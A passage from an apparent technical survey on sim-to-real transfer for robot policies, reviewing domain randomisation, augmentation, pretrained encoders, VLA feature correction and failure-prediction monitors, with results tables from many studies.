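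To test the textures, Sadeghi and Levine trained networks to mark free space and tried them on 620 real photographs. Random textures and lighting gave better results than fixed ones in the same corridors, and better results than a realistic 3D scan from one of the two buildings in the photographs. The scan covered less varied surroundings, so the result shows that variety can matter more than realism, though realism may still help. The training corridors contained no reflective glass doors, and on one flight the drone crashed into one.

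In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used domain randomisation to train a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a series of target orientations. One network estimated the block's pose from three camera images, and a separate policy moved the fingers. The pose network learned only from rendered images with random materials, lights and camera positions. Its position error was 3.1 mm on images from the renderer used in training and 9.3 mm on real images.

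The real hand achieved a median of 11.5 successful rotations in a row with cameras tracking the block, and 13 with motion-capture markers on it. Each median comes from ten trials, and the camera trials ranged from 1 to 46 rotations, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Motion capture tracked the fingertips in both cases, so the hand was not ready for use outside the laboratory.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also randomised physical properties such as friction and mass. A policy trained without any randomisation had a median of zero rotations on the real hand. This policy used motion capture instead of camera images, so the result concerns the physics and not the images. Learning to turn the block took about 3 years of simulated experience (1.5 hours of computing) without randomisation and about 100 years (50 hours) with it.

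### Recent robots trained in simulation

Graphics and computing power have improved greatly since then. Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, trained a humanoid robot to open doors and walk through them using colour images and joint readings. They first trained a policy that was given the door's exact position. They then used DAgger to train a second policy to imitate the first from images, and improved the second policy with reinforcement learning.

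On real doors it had never encountered, the robot succeeded in 83% of attempts. People steering the same robot succeeded in 80% if they had months of full-time practice and 60% if they were beginners. The researchers also compared several kinds of visual variation, with 120 trials on unseen doors for each:

| Variation in training | Push door, lever | Pull door, lever | Push bar |
|---|---|---|---|
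| None, everything grey | 10.8% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Solid colours, varied lighting | 67.5% | 65.8% | 70.0% |
| A tenth of the textures, fixed lighting | 58.3% | 50.8% | 76.7% |
| A tenth of the textures, varied lighting | 79.2% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| All textures, fixed lighting | 73.3% | 55.8% | 76.7% |
| All textures, varied lighting | 85.8% | 80.8% | 85.0% |

Solid colours and varied lighting provided most of the improvement. Realistic textures added another 15 to 18 points. On two of the three door types, a tenth of the texture collection was enough to produce more than half of that gain. Xue and colleagues compare the solid-colour version to Tobin and colleagues' 2017 method, but that method also used gradients and checker patterns, so the comparison probably understates how well it works. It is unclear whether these 120 trials used simulated or real doors. In simulation, the test textures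 were new but came from the same kind of source as the training textures, which would favour the version with all textures.

Other humanoid results support the same conclusion. The robot in *VIRAL* (2025) walked between tables, placing and picking up objects, for up to 54 cycles. Its training varied lighting, materials, camera settings, image quality and sensor delays. *VLK* (2026) measured the effects of randomising lighting and cameras in training, using a simulated walking test in which both were altered. The success rate was 41% without randomisation, 48% with only cameras randomised, 87% with only lighting randomised and 90% with both.

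For robot arms, *MolmoB0T* (2026) reports one of the strongest results. Its training data consist of 1.7 million simulated demonstrations with varied lights, textures, cameras, friction and object positions. In 120 real pick-and-place trials across four settings, its main policy succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, which had learned from real robot data. The paper attributes the lead to the simulated data, but the choice of model also mattered. A policy with the older π0 design, trained on the same kind of data, succeeded only 46.5% of the time, and its 7-point lead over π0.5 could be due to chance in 120 trials.

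The same paper found that increasing the number of simulated environments had little effect when the number of demonstrations stayed at 50,000. The 2017 work needed many textures, but this policy may have needed less visual variety from the simulator because each environment already had several rooms and the policy used a frozen image encoder pretrained on large collections of pictures.

Good results in simulation do not always carry over to real robots. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), image-based policies with randomised training succeeded in 84% of simulated attempts at a task called Drawer, but only 15% of attempts on a real robot. On two other tasks, success rates were higher on the real robot, rising from 55% to 85% for Peg and from 44% to 56% for Leg. The simulation-trained policies still did far better than policies trained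 on 100 real demonstrations, which succeeded about 2% of the time.

Baik and Lee (2026), in *SimVLA*, compared simulated and real training data for a two-armed robot on wheels. They measured the share of each task's subgoals that the robot completed. A π0.5 model fine-tuned on 200 real demonstrations per task reached 67.8% in the mock kitchen where they had recorded the demonstrations, but only 21.3% in a pantry and 29% in a real home. Their own model, trained entirely on simulated robot data, averaged 54.4%, with similar results in all three places. The places had different sets of tasks, so the π0.5 model's drops are approximate. Random appearance was only one part of the simulated training, which also included questions about the scene and recordings of the policy's own attempts.

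*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* gives a cleaner comparison on a real task, though with much lower scores. A policy trained in a simulator with no variation succeeded in 1 of 20 attempts in the normal scene and 6 of 240 in altered scenes. Varying only the backgrounds in training raised these counts to 6 of 20 and 24 of 240, which still left a 90% failure rate in altered scenes. The gain extended to new lighting, distractors and objects, so varying one property can help with others.

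### Altering images during reinforcement learning

Image augmentation changes the finished picture, so it needs no access to the simulator's textures or lights. A random shift moves the picture by a few pixels. Colour augmentation changes brightness, contrast, saturation or hue. An overlay blends the camera image o with an unrelated photograph x, giving (1 − λ)o + λx, where λ is the photograph's weight.

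In imitation learning, the altered image simply keeps the expert's action as its label. Many reinforcement learning algorithms have no such label. They learn a value function Q(o, a), which estimates the total future reward after action a, and move each estimate towards a target computed from the next image o⁺:

y = r + γ max_b Q(o⁺, b).

Here r is the immediate reward, b ranges over the possible next actions, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. If a strong augmentation changes o⁺, the target changes too, so the network has to fit different targets for the same situation.

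Taking the maximum makes this worse because it favours actions the network overestimates. Suppose two actions are equally good and augmentation adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ to each estimate. The larger estimate is then too high by σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, on average. Each target carries this excess back to the previous step. If the errors never shrink, the total excess approaches 0.56σ × γ/(1 − γ), which is about 56σ for γ = 0.99. Practical algorithms limit this bias, for example by using the lower of two value estimates, but the targets still fluctuate.

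Two methods from 2021 keep strong augmentation away from the targets. SVEA computes y from the original next image. It then trains the value estimates for both the original current image o and its altered copy õ towards that same target:

L = ½[Q(o, a) − y]² + ½[Q(õ, a) − y]².

The network thus learns that the alteration does not affect the value, while the target stays stable. SODA (soft data augmentation) separates the two tasks further by training the value function without the strong alterations. A second training objective makes the encoder's features for a strongly altered image predict its features for the original.

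Researchers often test such methods on simulated control tasks from DMControl, such as balancing a pole or making a figure walk. One benchmark gives these tasks random colours or moving video backgrounds, and the Distracting Control Suite also changes the camera's pose. Altering colours and overlaying images during training resembles the new colours and backgrounds in these tests, but does little to prepare an agent for a moved camera. Randomly shifting the image doesn't reproduce camera movement either, because it moves every pixel by the same amount, while moving a camera shifts nearby objects more than distant ones. Tinting the whole picture was a similarly poor match for the repainted houses.

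### Repainting demonstrations with generative models

Generative image models can make more realistic changes. Software can outline the robot and the task's objects in a recorded demonstration, and a model can then fill the rest of the picture with a different kitchen or workshop. The recorded actions remain valid because the arm and its target have not moved. Replacing the target itself is riskier. If a wide bowl replaced a narrow cup, the recorded grasp would miss or collide with it, so the new object needs a similar shape and size. The edits must also be consistent across frames and cameras. Generated images had already helped in the restyled navigation buildings and on Xing and colleagues' real arm.

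*RoboRender* (2026) uses a video model to turn simulated training data into photorealistic footage. Policies trained on this footage succeeded in 71% of real attempts on average. That is about 3.6 times the rate with domain randomisation (implying roughly 20%) and 7.1 times the rate with the plain simulator (roughly 10%). Domain randomisation improved pick-and-place and tasks that involved moving around, but it still failed on tasks that required visual precision. The generated footage replaces real demonstrations of the new task, but the approach still depends on real video because the video model learned from recordings of real robots.

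### What the policy learns to ignore

Randomising a property teaches a policy to ignore it if the correct answer stays the same. This helps on a new robot or in a new room as long as the random range covers the real change and the task does not depend on the property. The range did not cover the real change in the glass door example, or for the wheeled robot in the photo studio, whose success on new floors fell after training with random plain colours but no textures.

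The second condition fails when augmentation changes something the instruction refers to. Suppose a demonstration shows a robot picking up a red ball next to a blue one, with the instruction "pick up the red ball". If the software rotates all hues by a random angle, the ball the robot picks up may look green, blue or yellow, but the instruction stays the same. The policy can no longer use colour to work out which ball to take, so it can do no better than guess.

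Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, measured this cost. They trained SmolVLA on LIBERO tasks with and without strong random changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The augmented model coped well with difficult lighting, which severely reduced the ordinary model's success. The researchers then removed all colour from the test images:

| LIBERO suite | Ordinary training: colour / greyscale | With augmentation: colour / greyscale |
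|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 81.2% / 0.0% | 79.4% / 80.1% |
| Object | 89.4% / 10.0% | 89.8% / 90.5% |
| Long | 58.4% / 0.0% | 50.2% / 47.8% |

The augmented model did about as well without colour as with it, so it had largely stopped using colour. This barely showed in the ordinary scores, because these tasks rarely require a robot to tell objects of the same shape apart by colour.

Watanabe and colleagues asked a real robot arm to take either the red or the blue ball from a pair that differed only in colour. They also tested a version of the augmentation that never changed the hue. Each model made 80 attempts under normal lighting. The last two columns are calculated from the published success rates and the share of failures in which the robot took the wrong ball.

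| Model | Success | Right ball | Wrong ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, ordinary training | 78.8% | 63 | 2 |
| SmolVLA, all colour properties varied | 48.8% | 39 | 37 |
| SmolVLA, hue kept fixed | 95.0% | 76 | 0 |
| π0.5, ordinary training | 47.5% | 38 | 35 |
| π0.5, hue kept fixed | 51.3% | 41 | 39 |

With all colour properties varied, SmolVLA chose the right ball about half the time, as expected from the hue argument. It could still grasp, picking up one of the balls in 76 of 80 attempts. Keeping the hue fixed restored its ability to choose correctly, and it still succeeded in 88.8% of attempts under difficult lighting. But preserving hue doesn't guarantee that a model will use colour, because π0.5 chose almost at random even after ordinary fine-tuning, which the researchers attribute to its pretraining.

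A simulator can randomise objects' colours without making colour words meaningless, by writing instructions that match the colours, so that "red" always refers to whichever object is red. *MolmoB0T*'s simulated data include randomised textures and a pick-and-place task that uses colour. In simulation, its main policy succeeded in 67.8% of episodes on that task, compared with 66.4% on the ordinary task of placing an object into a container. By contrast, the detector of Tobin and colleagues recognised objects by size and shape because their colours were random in every image, so it could not have told a red cube from a blue one.

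If the correct action depends on a randomised property, training encourages the policy to estimate that property instead of ignoring it. For the robot hand, the best finger movements depend on the block's size, which changed between episodes. After five seconds of handling a simulated block, the policy's memory contained enough information to tell in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. On the real hand, versions without memory achieved medians of 3 and 3.5 rotations, compared with 13 for the version with memory.

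### Training against several kinds of disturbance

A robot outside the laboratory may face noisy cameras, inaccurate motors and unusually worded instructions at the same time. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained VLAs to handle such disturbances together. They tested 17 kinds of disturbance, affecting images, surroundings, instructions and actions.

Their method adds two terms to the usual imitation loss. The input term alters the image or instruction without changing the task and trains the policy to produce the original action. The output term adds a small error to the recorded action, chosen to increase the training loss as much as possible, and also trains the policy on the result. This makes the policy less sensitive to small deviations in its own movements.

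The method also decides which input disturbance to practise. At training step n, it selects the disturbance i with the highest score

r_i + α√(ln n / n_i),

where r_i is the recent increase in loss that the disturbance caused, n_i is how often the method has selected it, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term favours the most harmful disturbances. The second gives neglected ones another chance, since their effect may have changed as the policy learned.

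On LIBERO, with π0 as the starting model, the average success rates over all 17 disturbances were:

| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary π0 | 62.6% |
| Randomly chosen input disturbances | 61.8% |
| RobustVLA without the input term | 64.8% |
| RobustVLA without the selection rule | 69.3% |
| RobustVLA without the output term | 71.7% |
| Full RobustVLA | 76.6% |

Random selection, which the paper treats as domain randomisation, did not help on average. It raised the success rate from 20.8% to 54.5% with dead pixels, but lowered it from 93.1% to 80.8% with irrelevant objects and from 79.2% to 56.7% with misleading instructions. Training on many disturbances can therefore make a policy perform worse under some of them.

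Full RobustVLA improved on π0 in all 17 tests and lost only half a point without disturbances. Four image problems (dead pixels, random noise, rotation and shifts) account for about two thirds of its average gain of 14 points. New lighting contributed almost nothing, because π0 already succeeded in 94.3% of those episodes. When an external force pushed the arm, which was not part of the training, success rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%.

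Guo and colleagues also tested the method on a real arm. With 25 demonstrations of picking up a bowl, both π0 and RobustVLA succeeded every time without disturbances. With disturbances, π0 succeeded in 37.5% of attempts and RobustVLA in 92.5%. Using 50 ordinary demonstrations raised π0's success rate under disturbances to 60%, but 100 raised it only to 65%, while RobustVLA reached 95% with 100. Some disturbances were physical, such as a neon light, extra objects and altered motor calibration, but the researchers added the camera faults in software, as they had in simulation.

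## Pretrained image encoders under visual shift

Domain randomisation and augmentation make a policy's own training images more varied. Engineers can also start with an encoder that has already learned from a large image collection. DINOv2 learned from 142 million images, and CLIP from 400 million captioned ones. The engineer feeds the encoder's features into a new network that chooses actions, then trains the policy in one of three ways:

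- Frozen: only the new network learns, and the encoder stays as it was.
- Full fine-tuning: training also adjusts every parameter of the encoder.
- Partial fine-tuning: training adjusts only the encoder's last few layers.

Pretrained features may change less under an appearance shift because pretraining directly discourages some of these changes. DINOv2's training rewards similar features for differently cropped and recoloured copies of the same picture. CLIP's training rewards features that match the caption, and a photo of a mug usually has much the same caption in any light. An encoder trained only on data from one robot at one table gets no such signal.

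Freezing the encoder protects these features but doesn't prevent shortcuts. In the formula a = h(E(φ(s, v))), freezing fixes the encoder E, but training still fits the rule h to the robot's data alone. If the features record the table's colour as well as the mug's position, h can rely on the colour. This may be partly why frozen DINOv2 helped in the repainted houses and frozen MAE did not. Fine-tuning lets the encoder adjust to the task, but it can also erase what the encoder learned in pretraining (catastrophic forgetting).

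### Encoders that separate objects from background

Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, looked for properties that predict how well a manipulation policy copes with visual changes. Encoders pretrained on images relevant to manipulation did not necessarily generalise better than encoders trained on standard collections such as ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. A better predictor than relevance to manipulation was emergent segmentation, which is how well an encoder separates objects from their background without being trained to do so.

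Vision transformers cut an image into small square patches. In each layer, the network computes attention weights, which set how much each patch's features draw on those of every other patch. These weights can be displayed as a map over the image, and in some encoders the map roughly outlines the objects. The Jaccard index measures how well the region the map highlights, A, matches the region the object actually occupies, B. It equals |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| and ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. An engineer can compute it without training a policy or using a robot.

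A plausible reason for the link is that when a mug's image patches take information mainly from each other, a new tablecloth changes the mug's features less. But the link is a correlation, and an encoder with sharp object outlines could also differ from the others in its training images or size.

*The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) trained 240 encoders and 11,520 policies. The encoders were autoencoders, which learn by compressing and reconstructing images. Some policies worked on a real robot without fine-tuning or domain randomisation, which surprised the researchers.

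### Why two studies of model-based agents disagree

Pretrained encoders had mostly been helpful in earlier work on imitation learning and on reinforcement learning without a world model. In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024) found no such benefit for agents that learn a world model. They connected frozen encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, to DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 through one trainable layer. Across ten simulated tasks, such as making a figure walk or stacking cubes, agents that trained their own encoder from scratch usually learned at least as fast as agents using the frozen ones, and on average did better under new conditions.

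The researchers traced the problem to errors in predicting rewards. In a test with a swinging pendulum, agents with larger errors in predicting rewards tended to do worse on the tasks (correlation −0.66). Errors in predicting the next state had little relation to performance (−0.22). Pretraining never involves the robot's rewards, so a frozen encoder may discard details that determine them.

Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reached a different conclusion with DreamerV3. They compared an encoder trained from scratch with frozen, partly fine-tuned and fully fine-tuned versions of DINOv2 and CLIP. The tasks were picking up an object with a simulated arm and driving on a motorway in CARLA. They rescaled each agent's total reward so that 0 matches random actions and 1 is the theoretical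 maximum. The table shows the share of this score that agents lost.

| Change | Encoder trained from scratch | Most robust DINOv2 version |
|---|---|---|
| Darker wooden table, with new objects and positions | 106% | 28% (partly fine-tuned) |
| Driving in milder bad weather | 79% | 6% (frozen) |
| Driving in severe weather and darkness | 87% | 33% (frozen) |

A loss of more than 100% means the agent did worse than it would have by acting at random. With the new table, agents whose encoders were trained from scratch or fully fine-tuned tended to turn the wrist camera away from it.

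The most important difference between the studies is probably what varied in training. Schneider and colleagues randomised properties such as background colour and object size, trained on 80% of the variations and tested on the remaining 20%. Their agents had therefore been trained to ignore differences in colour, much as in domain randomisation. Jones and colleagues kept table texture and weather constant during training and changed them only for testing.

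Jones and colleagues also ran an easier test, similar to the earlier study's, with new objects and positions but the same table. Performance fell by only 4.7% on average, and agents with pretrained encoders again did worse than those trained from scratch. So whether pretraining helped depended on the test, even with the same agents. This is consistent with the results from the repainted houses, where the paint never varied in training and DINOv2 features more than halved TD-MPC2's drop in performance on new surfaces.

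Frozen encoders were also robust under the severe changes, so freezing does not explain the disagreement. Partial fine-tuning did even better in three of the four combinations of encoder and task, perhaps because it let the encoder adjust to the rewards without forgetting too much. Full fine-tuning scored well under training conditions but failed under the most severe changes.

The size of the benefit is less certain. The pretrained encoders received higher-resolution images than the scratch-trained one (224 × 224 pixels compared with 128 × 128) and had 4 to 17 times as many parameters. Each agent type had only three training runs per task, and the evaluation used only one replacement table. A useful further test would vary the table's texture while training the scratch-trained agent. If that closed the gap, pretraining would mainly be a substitute for varied task data.

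Jones and colleagues also checked which encoder properties were associated with robustness. The Jaccard index correlated with performance under the most severe changes at 0.80 for driving and 0.81 for the arm. ImageNet accuracy correlated more strongly, at 0.92 and 0.86, although earlier work on frozen encoders had found it uninformative. The researchers explain that fine-tuning damages both segmentation and ImageNet classification, so both scores partly measure forgetting. Each correlation is based on only six encoder versions. Partial fine-tuning lowered both scores yet usually improved robustness, so an encoder with better segmentation will not always produce a better policy.

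### Displaced features after a camera moves

In a VLA, the encoder passes its features to a language model and an action network that have learned to interpret them. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that failures under a moved camera arise mainly because the new view shifts the features outside the range that these later parts learned to use, although they could still carry out the task. If so, correcting the features should restore performance without retraining the rest of the model.

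Their simplest correction, Feature Token Modulation (FTM), has four steps:

1. Move the camera and record one human demonstration of each task.
2. Freeze the model and insert an adjustment after the encoder. It replaces the features F of each image patch with (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β, where γ and β are lists of 2,048 numbers and ⊙ multiplies matching entries.
3. Train only γ and β, so that the model's actions match those in the demonstrations.
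4. Apply the same γ and β to every patch during later attempts.

Feature Linear Adaptation (FLA) uses the same demonstrations but adjusts layers inside the encoder. Each of these layers multiplies its input by a matrix W. FLA keeps W fixed and adds the product BA of two thin matrices, which are the only parts it trains. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and thin matrices of width 16, that means 32,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. This technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), can also adjust the whole VLA. Li and colleagues compared the corrections on π0.5 in altered LIBERO scenes:

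| Correction | Trainable numbers | Moved camera | Light | Texture | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.5% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| FTM | 4,000 | 87.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| FLA | 4.7 million | 90.8% | 96.8% | 97.1% | 94.6% |
| LoRA on the whole model | 467 million | 90.3% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 94.5% |

The large gains are all in the camera column because π0.5 already performed well under the other changes. FLA and whole-model LoRA did about equally well overall, though FLA did slightly better after the largest camera movements (87.9% compared with 85.6%).

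These methods are domain adaptation because they need demonstrations from the new camera position. Even one per task comes to 40 for LIBERO's four suites. If the camera moved again, the robot would probably need new demonstrations. On a real arm, Li and colleagues used one demonstration for each of five tasks and report consistent success from the new viewpoint. They give a success rate of 90.7% for FLA with imperfect demonstrations, such as ones with awkward grasps, but no results for individual tasks.

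Because γ and β are the same for every patch, they cannot move an object's features from one part of the image to another. FTM's success is therefore good evidence that the later parts of π0.5 could already act on objects in unfamiliar image positions.

But the results do not show that displaced features were the only cause of failure. A stricter test would correct only the later parts, using equally few parameters, and check whether that works less well. Because the wrist camera's view did not change, the correction may also have worked partly by making the policy rely less on the scene camera. Some of the VLAs that Fei and colleagues tested could still complete many LIBERO episodes with the scene camera blacked out.

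Li and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. They assume that a small change in features z causes at most a proportional change in the policy's choice of actions g, so that d(g(z), g(z′)) ≤ L‖z − z′‖, where d measures how much two action distributions differ. A correction that brings the features closer to a reference point therefore also brings the actions closer to those chosen at that point. But their reference point is the average of all training features, so a correction that matched it perfectly would give every image the same features, and the policy could not tell one image from another. It would be more useful to compare the features of the same situation before and after the visual change.

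### Measuring displacement with paired images

*How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models* (Chun, Jeong and Kim, October 2026) studies world action models rather than VLAs. World action models, such as FastWAM, are policies built on a model that generates or edits images or video. The researchers rendered 40 unaltered LIBERO scenes and 1,200 versions with changes to lighting, background, image noise or camera position, keeping the simulated objects and robot in exactly the same state.

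For an unaltered image x and its altered version Tx, the displacement is d = h(Tx) − h(x), where h gives the features in one layer of the image or video model. The researchers then measured whether d points in a direction that could confuse the policy. The differences among the 40 unaltered scenes span 39 directions in feature space. If Pd is the part of d that lies along those directions, the score is

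q = 1 − ‖Pd‖² / ‖d‖².

Suppose the features consist of two numbers, and unaltered scenes differ only in the first. If new lighting shifts the features by (3, 4), the squared length of the shift is 25, of which 16 comes from the second number, so q is 16/25, or 0.64. When q is near 1, a policy could learn to ignore the shift and still tell scenes apart, but when q is near 0, the shift resembles a change of scene.

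Chun and colleagues measured q in nine models before any robot training and compared it with the success of policies built on those models. Three of the policies' results, including the one for Wan2.2, come from earlier papers. These are five of the nine comparisons, averaged over the four kinds of change:

| Image or video model | Average q | Success in altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 (used in FastWAM) | 0.594 | 46.5% |
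| FlashMotion | 0.645 | 64.0% |
| FLUX.2 without pretraining | 0.724 | 63.9% |
| Kiwi-Edit | 0.786 | 77.1% |
| FLUX.2 | 0.799 | 89.0% |

Across all nine models, the correlation between the two averages is 0.91, or 0.79 without Wan2.2, which has the lowest values on both. It is much weaker for lighting alone, at 0.48. The two versions of FLUX.2 give the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture. Between them, pretraining raised q by 0.075 and success by 25 points, but it may have improved other properties of the features too.

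Robot training also changed how far the features moved when the camera moved. In the policy built on FLUX.2, the squared size of these displacements grew about 2.5 to 2.7 times, but the variation among unaltered scenes grew 13.4 times, so the displacements became about five times smaller relative to that variation. In FastWAM, variation among scenes grew only 4.4 times, while the part of the displacement that could be mistaken for a different scene grew 5.6 times. A policy can therefore become more robust even as its features move further, provided that the features of different scenes move apart faster.

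Chun and colleagues point out that their evidence is observational and comes only from simulation. It supports the idea that displaced features matter, but it doesn't show whether correcting them would make these policies succeed.

### Predicting shapes instead of colours

Another approach is to train the policy to rely mainly on the shapes and positions of objects. A semantic mask labels the pixels that belong to the robot or a relevant object and leaves out colour and texture, like the segmentation features that helped navigation agents in unfamiliar buildings.

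Lou, Chi and colleagues (2026) trained *Mask World Model* (MWM) on such masks in two stages. They first trained a video model to predict future masks from recent camera images and an instruction. They then trained a second network to choose actions from the video model's internal features, while continuing to adjust the video model. Segmentation software supplied the masks during training, but the finished policy needs only ordinary camera images.

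The researchers tested MWM on a real arm with four tasks, including pouring water and putting a book on a shelf. They compared it with π0 and with GE-ACT, a policy built on a model that predicts future colour images. Each policy learned from 50 demonstrations per task and made 80 attempts under each condition.

| Policy | Unaltered | New tablecloth | New lighting | New object colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
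| GE-ACT | 23.8% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 15.0% |
| π0 | 38.8% | 13.8% | 17.5% | 26.3% |
| MWM | 67.5% | 27.5% | 56.3% | 42.5% |

MWM did best in every column, but partly because it was better at the tasks before anything changed. On average it kept 62% of its successes after a change, compared with 53% for GE-ACT and 49% for π0. With new object colours, it kept 63%, the same as GE-ACT and slightly less than π0. With a new tablecloth, it kept only 41%.

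The policy therefore remained sensitive to appearance despite the training in mask prediction. The model still receives colour images, and the second training stage rewards only correct actions. If the tablecloth helped the model predict the demonstrated actions, nothing in that stage would have stopped the model from using it.

### Marking the target

Huang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *MaskHarness-WAM*, use a mask as an input to tell the policy which object to handle. Their robot has to move several identical blocks or test tubes in a given order. For each object, the system works as follows:

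1. A planner works out which object comes next, such as the third block from the left.
2. Segmentation software outlines it in the view from the robot's head camera.
3. A vision-language model checks the outline and asks for a new one if it marks the wrong object.
4. The policy receives the mask and the ordinary camera images and moves the object.
5. The vision-language model compares the scene before and after, and continues to the next object only if the move succeeded.

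With blocks in unfamiliar colours, the system completed the whole sequence in 91.7% of trials. MaskWAM, a policy that receives a mask at the start but lacks the surrounding checks, reached 66.7%, and π0 reached 4.2%. Each figure comes from about 25 trials. Huang and colleagues built their own version of MaskWAM because its code was not available.

Both policies use a mask, so using one cannot explain the 25-point lead over MaskWAM. The lead more likely comes from the planning and checking, which matter for any long sequence, whatever the blocks' colour. The test also doesn't show a clear generalisation gap, because both policies scored higher with new colours than on the ordinary tasks with three, four and five blocks. On those tasks, MaskWAM scored 56%, 8% and 4%, while MaskHarness-WAM scored 84% to 88%, slightly below its result with new colours. The test with new colours may therefore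 have been easier in some other way.

### Separating where from what

A policy can also tie an object to the movement it was trained to perform on it. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot to rotate a carrot and push a banana back, then instructed it to rotate the banana. The VLA π0.5 usually chose the banana but pushed it back, as in training.

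The researchers' own policy, w²VLA, receives the object's name and the skill as separate commands. A frozen vision-language model compares the name with each patch of the image and produces a heatmap of the object's location. The policy combines its record of the robot's recent positions with general visual features, then with the heatmap, and finally with the skill. During training, they removed the general visual features half the time, so the policy could not rely on an object's appearance to choose the skill.

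In four such experiments, the researchers gave each attempt up to three points, for choosing the right object, using the right skill and finishing the task. All the policies scored at least 93% on familiar combinations. When the researchers swapped the skills, w²VLA scored 91.7% and π0.5 scored 38.2%. In one of the experiments, w²VLA scored 94.4% on swapped skills, while a version whose training never removed the visual features scored 58.3%.

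The researchers then trained w²VLA on all 40 LIBERO tasks and tested it on LIBERO-Plus. The figures for π0.5 come from another paper.

| Change | w²VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 96.9% |
| Noise | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| Background | 87.5% | 95.2% |
| Light | 87.0% | 96.1% |
| Layout | 67.3% | 86.0% |
| Starting pose | 59.9% | 76.6% |
| Camera | 9.8% | 72.0% |

In simulation, noise, new backgrounds and new lighting each lowered w²VLA's score by less than 2 points. These results overstate how robust its perception is, because Tsagkas and colleagues gave the policy each object's true outline from the simulator, which stays correct in any light. They did this because the heatmaps did not work for several LIBERO objects that look little like their names (the "cream cheese" is a plain blue box). On the real robot, where the policy used its own heatmaps, adding three to five unfamiliar objects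 lowered its score on familiar combinations by 16.6 points. The heatmaps remained sharp, but the robot sometimes closed its gripper in mid-air.

The drop to 9.8% with a moved camera occurred even though the policy still had the object's true outline in the new image. The researchers explain that the policy had learned which arm movement goes with each position in the image, and that this relationship holds only for the training camera.

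This complicates the claim that displaced features are the main cause of camera failures. That claim may hold for π0.5, whose training covered many robots and viewpoints, but w²VLA lacked a way to convert image positions into movements for a new camera. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest using depth readings and the camera's known position to express the object's location relative to the robot's base. Depth readings had already helped two of the models tested by Pumacay and colleagues handle a moved camera.

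### Warning signs before a failure

If a policy's features show signs of trouble early enough, a robot could stop or ask for help before it fails. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, looked for such signs in OpenVLA on five tasks from LIBERO's Long suite. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%, with 100 episodes per condition.

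The researchers recorded the activations (internal values) in one layer of OpenVLA's language network at every step. Without changing OpenVLA, they then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the last 20 steps before a failure from earlier steps and from successful episodes. The classifier converts a weighted sum of the activations into a score between 0 and 1.

The researchers evaluated the scores using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a random step from shortly before a failure scores higher than a random other step, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In failed episodes with the black rectangle, the best of three layers had an AUROC of 0.972 for the last 15 steps. A simpler warning sign, how much the chosen action varied when the image shifted slightly, had an AUROC of 0.496.

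The high figure does not show that the classifier can predict new failures. Mahato and Ren trained and tested it on the same tasks and starting positions, so it may have learned how these particular episodes unfold. They also set the time of failure at the end of the episode when their software detected no specific mistake, such as a dropped object, so a monitor that only tracked elapsed time could do well on those episodes.

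Without retraining, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.689 on images shifted sideways or vertically. It had therefore learned to do more than recognise a black rectangle, though its signal was much weaker on these images. Changing the colour balance caused no failures, so the researchers could not test the classifier under that change.

Frequent warnings would also make the monitor hard to use. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 5% of steps in unaltered scenes would exceed it. The best layer then produced 3.32 separate warnings per unaltered episode. Some may have been justified, since OpenVLA also fails in 43% of those episodes, but a robot that stopped at each warning would interrupt nearly every task several times. The researchers recommend testing the monitor on new starting positions and random seeds, with human-checked failure times.

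## Robots in homes they were not trained in

Most of the robot-arm tests so far changed one or two things and kept the rest of the workspace familiar. A robot in an unfamiliar home faces many changes at once. The worktop has a different colour and height, the sink and drawers are in different places, and the dishes have different shapes. Success shows that the robot coped with the combined appearance shift, layout shift and new objects, but not which of them was hard.

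### How π0.5 learned household tasks

The robotics company Physical Intelligence developed the VLA π0.5 for this situation. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, ran it on two types of wheeled robot, each with two arms, an adjustable torso and four cameras. The policy sets targets for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels 50 times a second, without separate software for planning paths or avoiding collisions. Its training data came from six kinds of source:

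- about 400 hours of household tasks by wheeled robots in about 100 homes
- recordings of fixed arms, which are easier to transport, in a wider range of homes
- laboratory recordings from many types of robot, including Open X-Embodiment, a public collection that pools data from many research groups
- labels for the steps within longer tasks, such as "pick up the pillow"
- web images with captions, questions and answers, or marked objects
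- step-by-step commands with which experts guided a robot through a task

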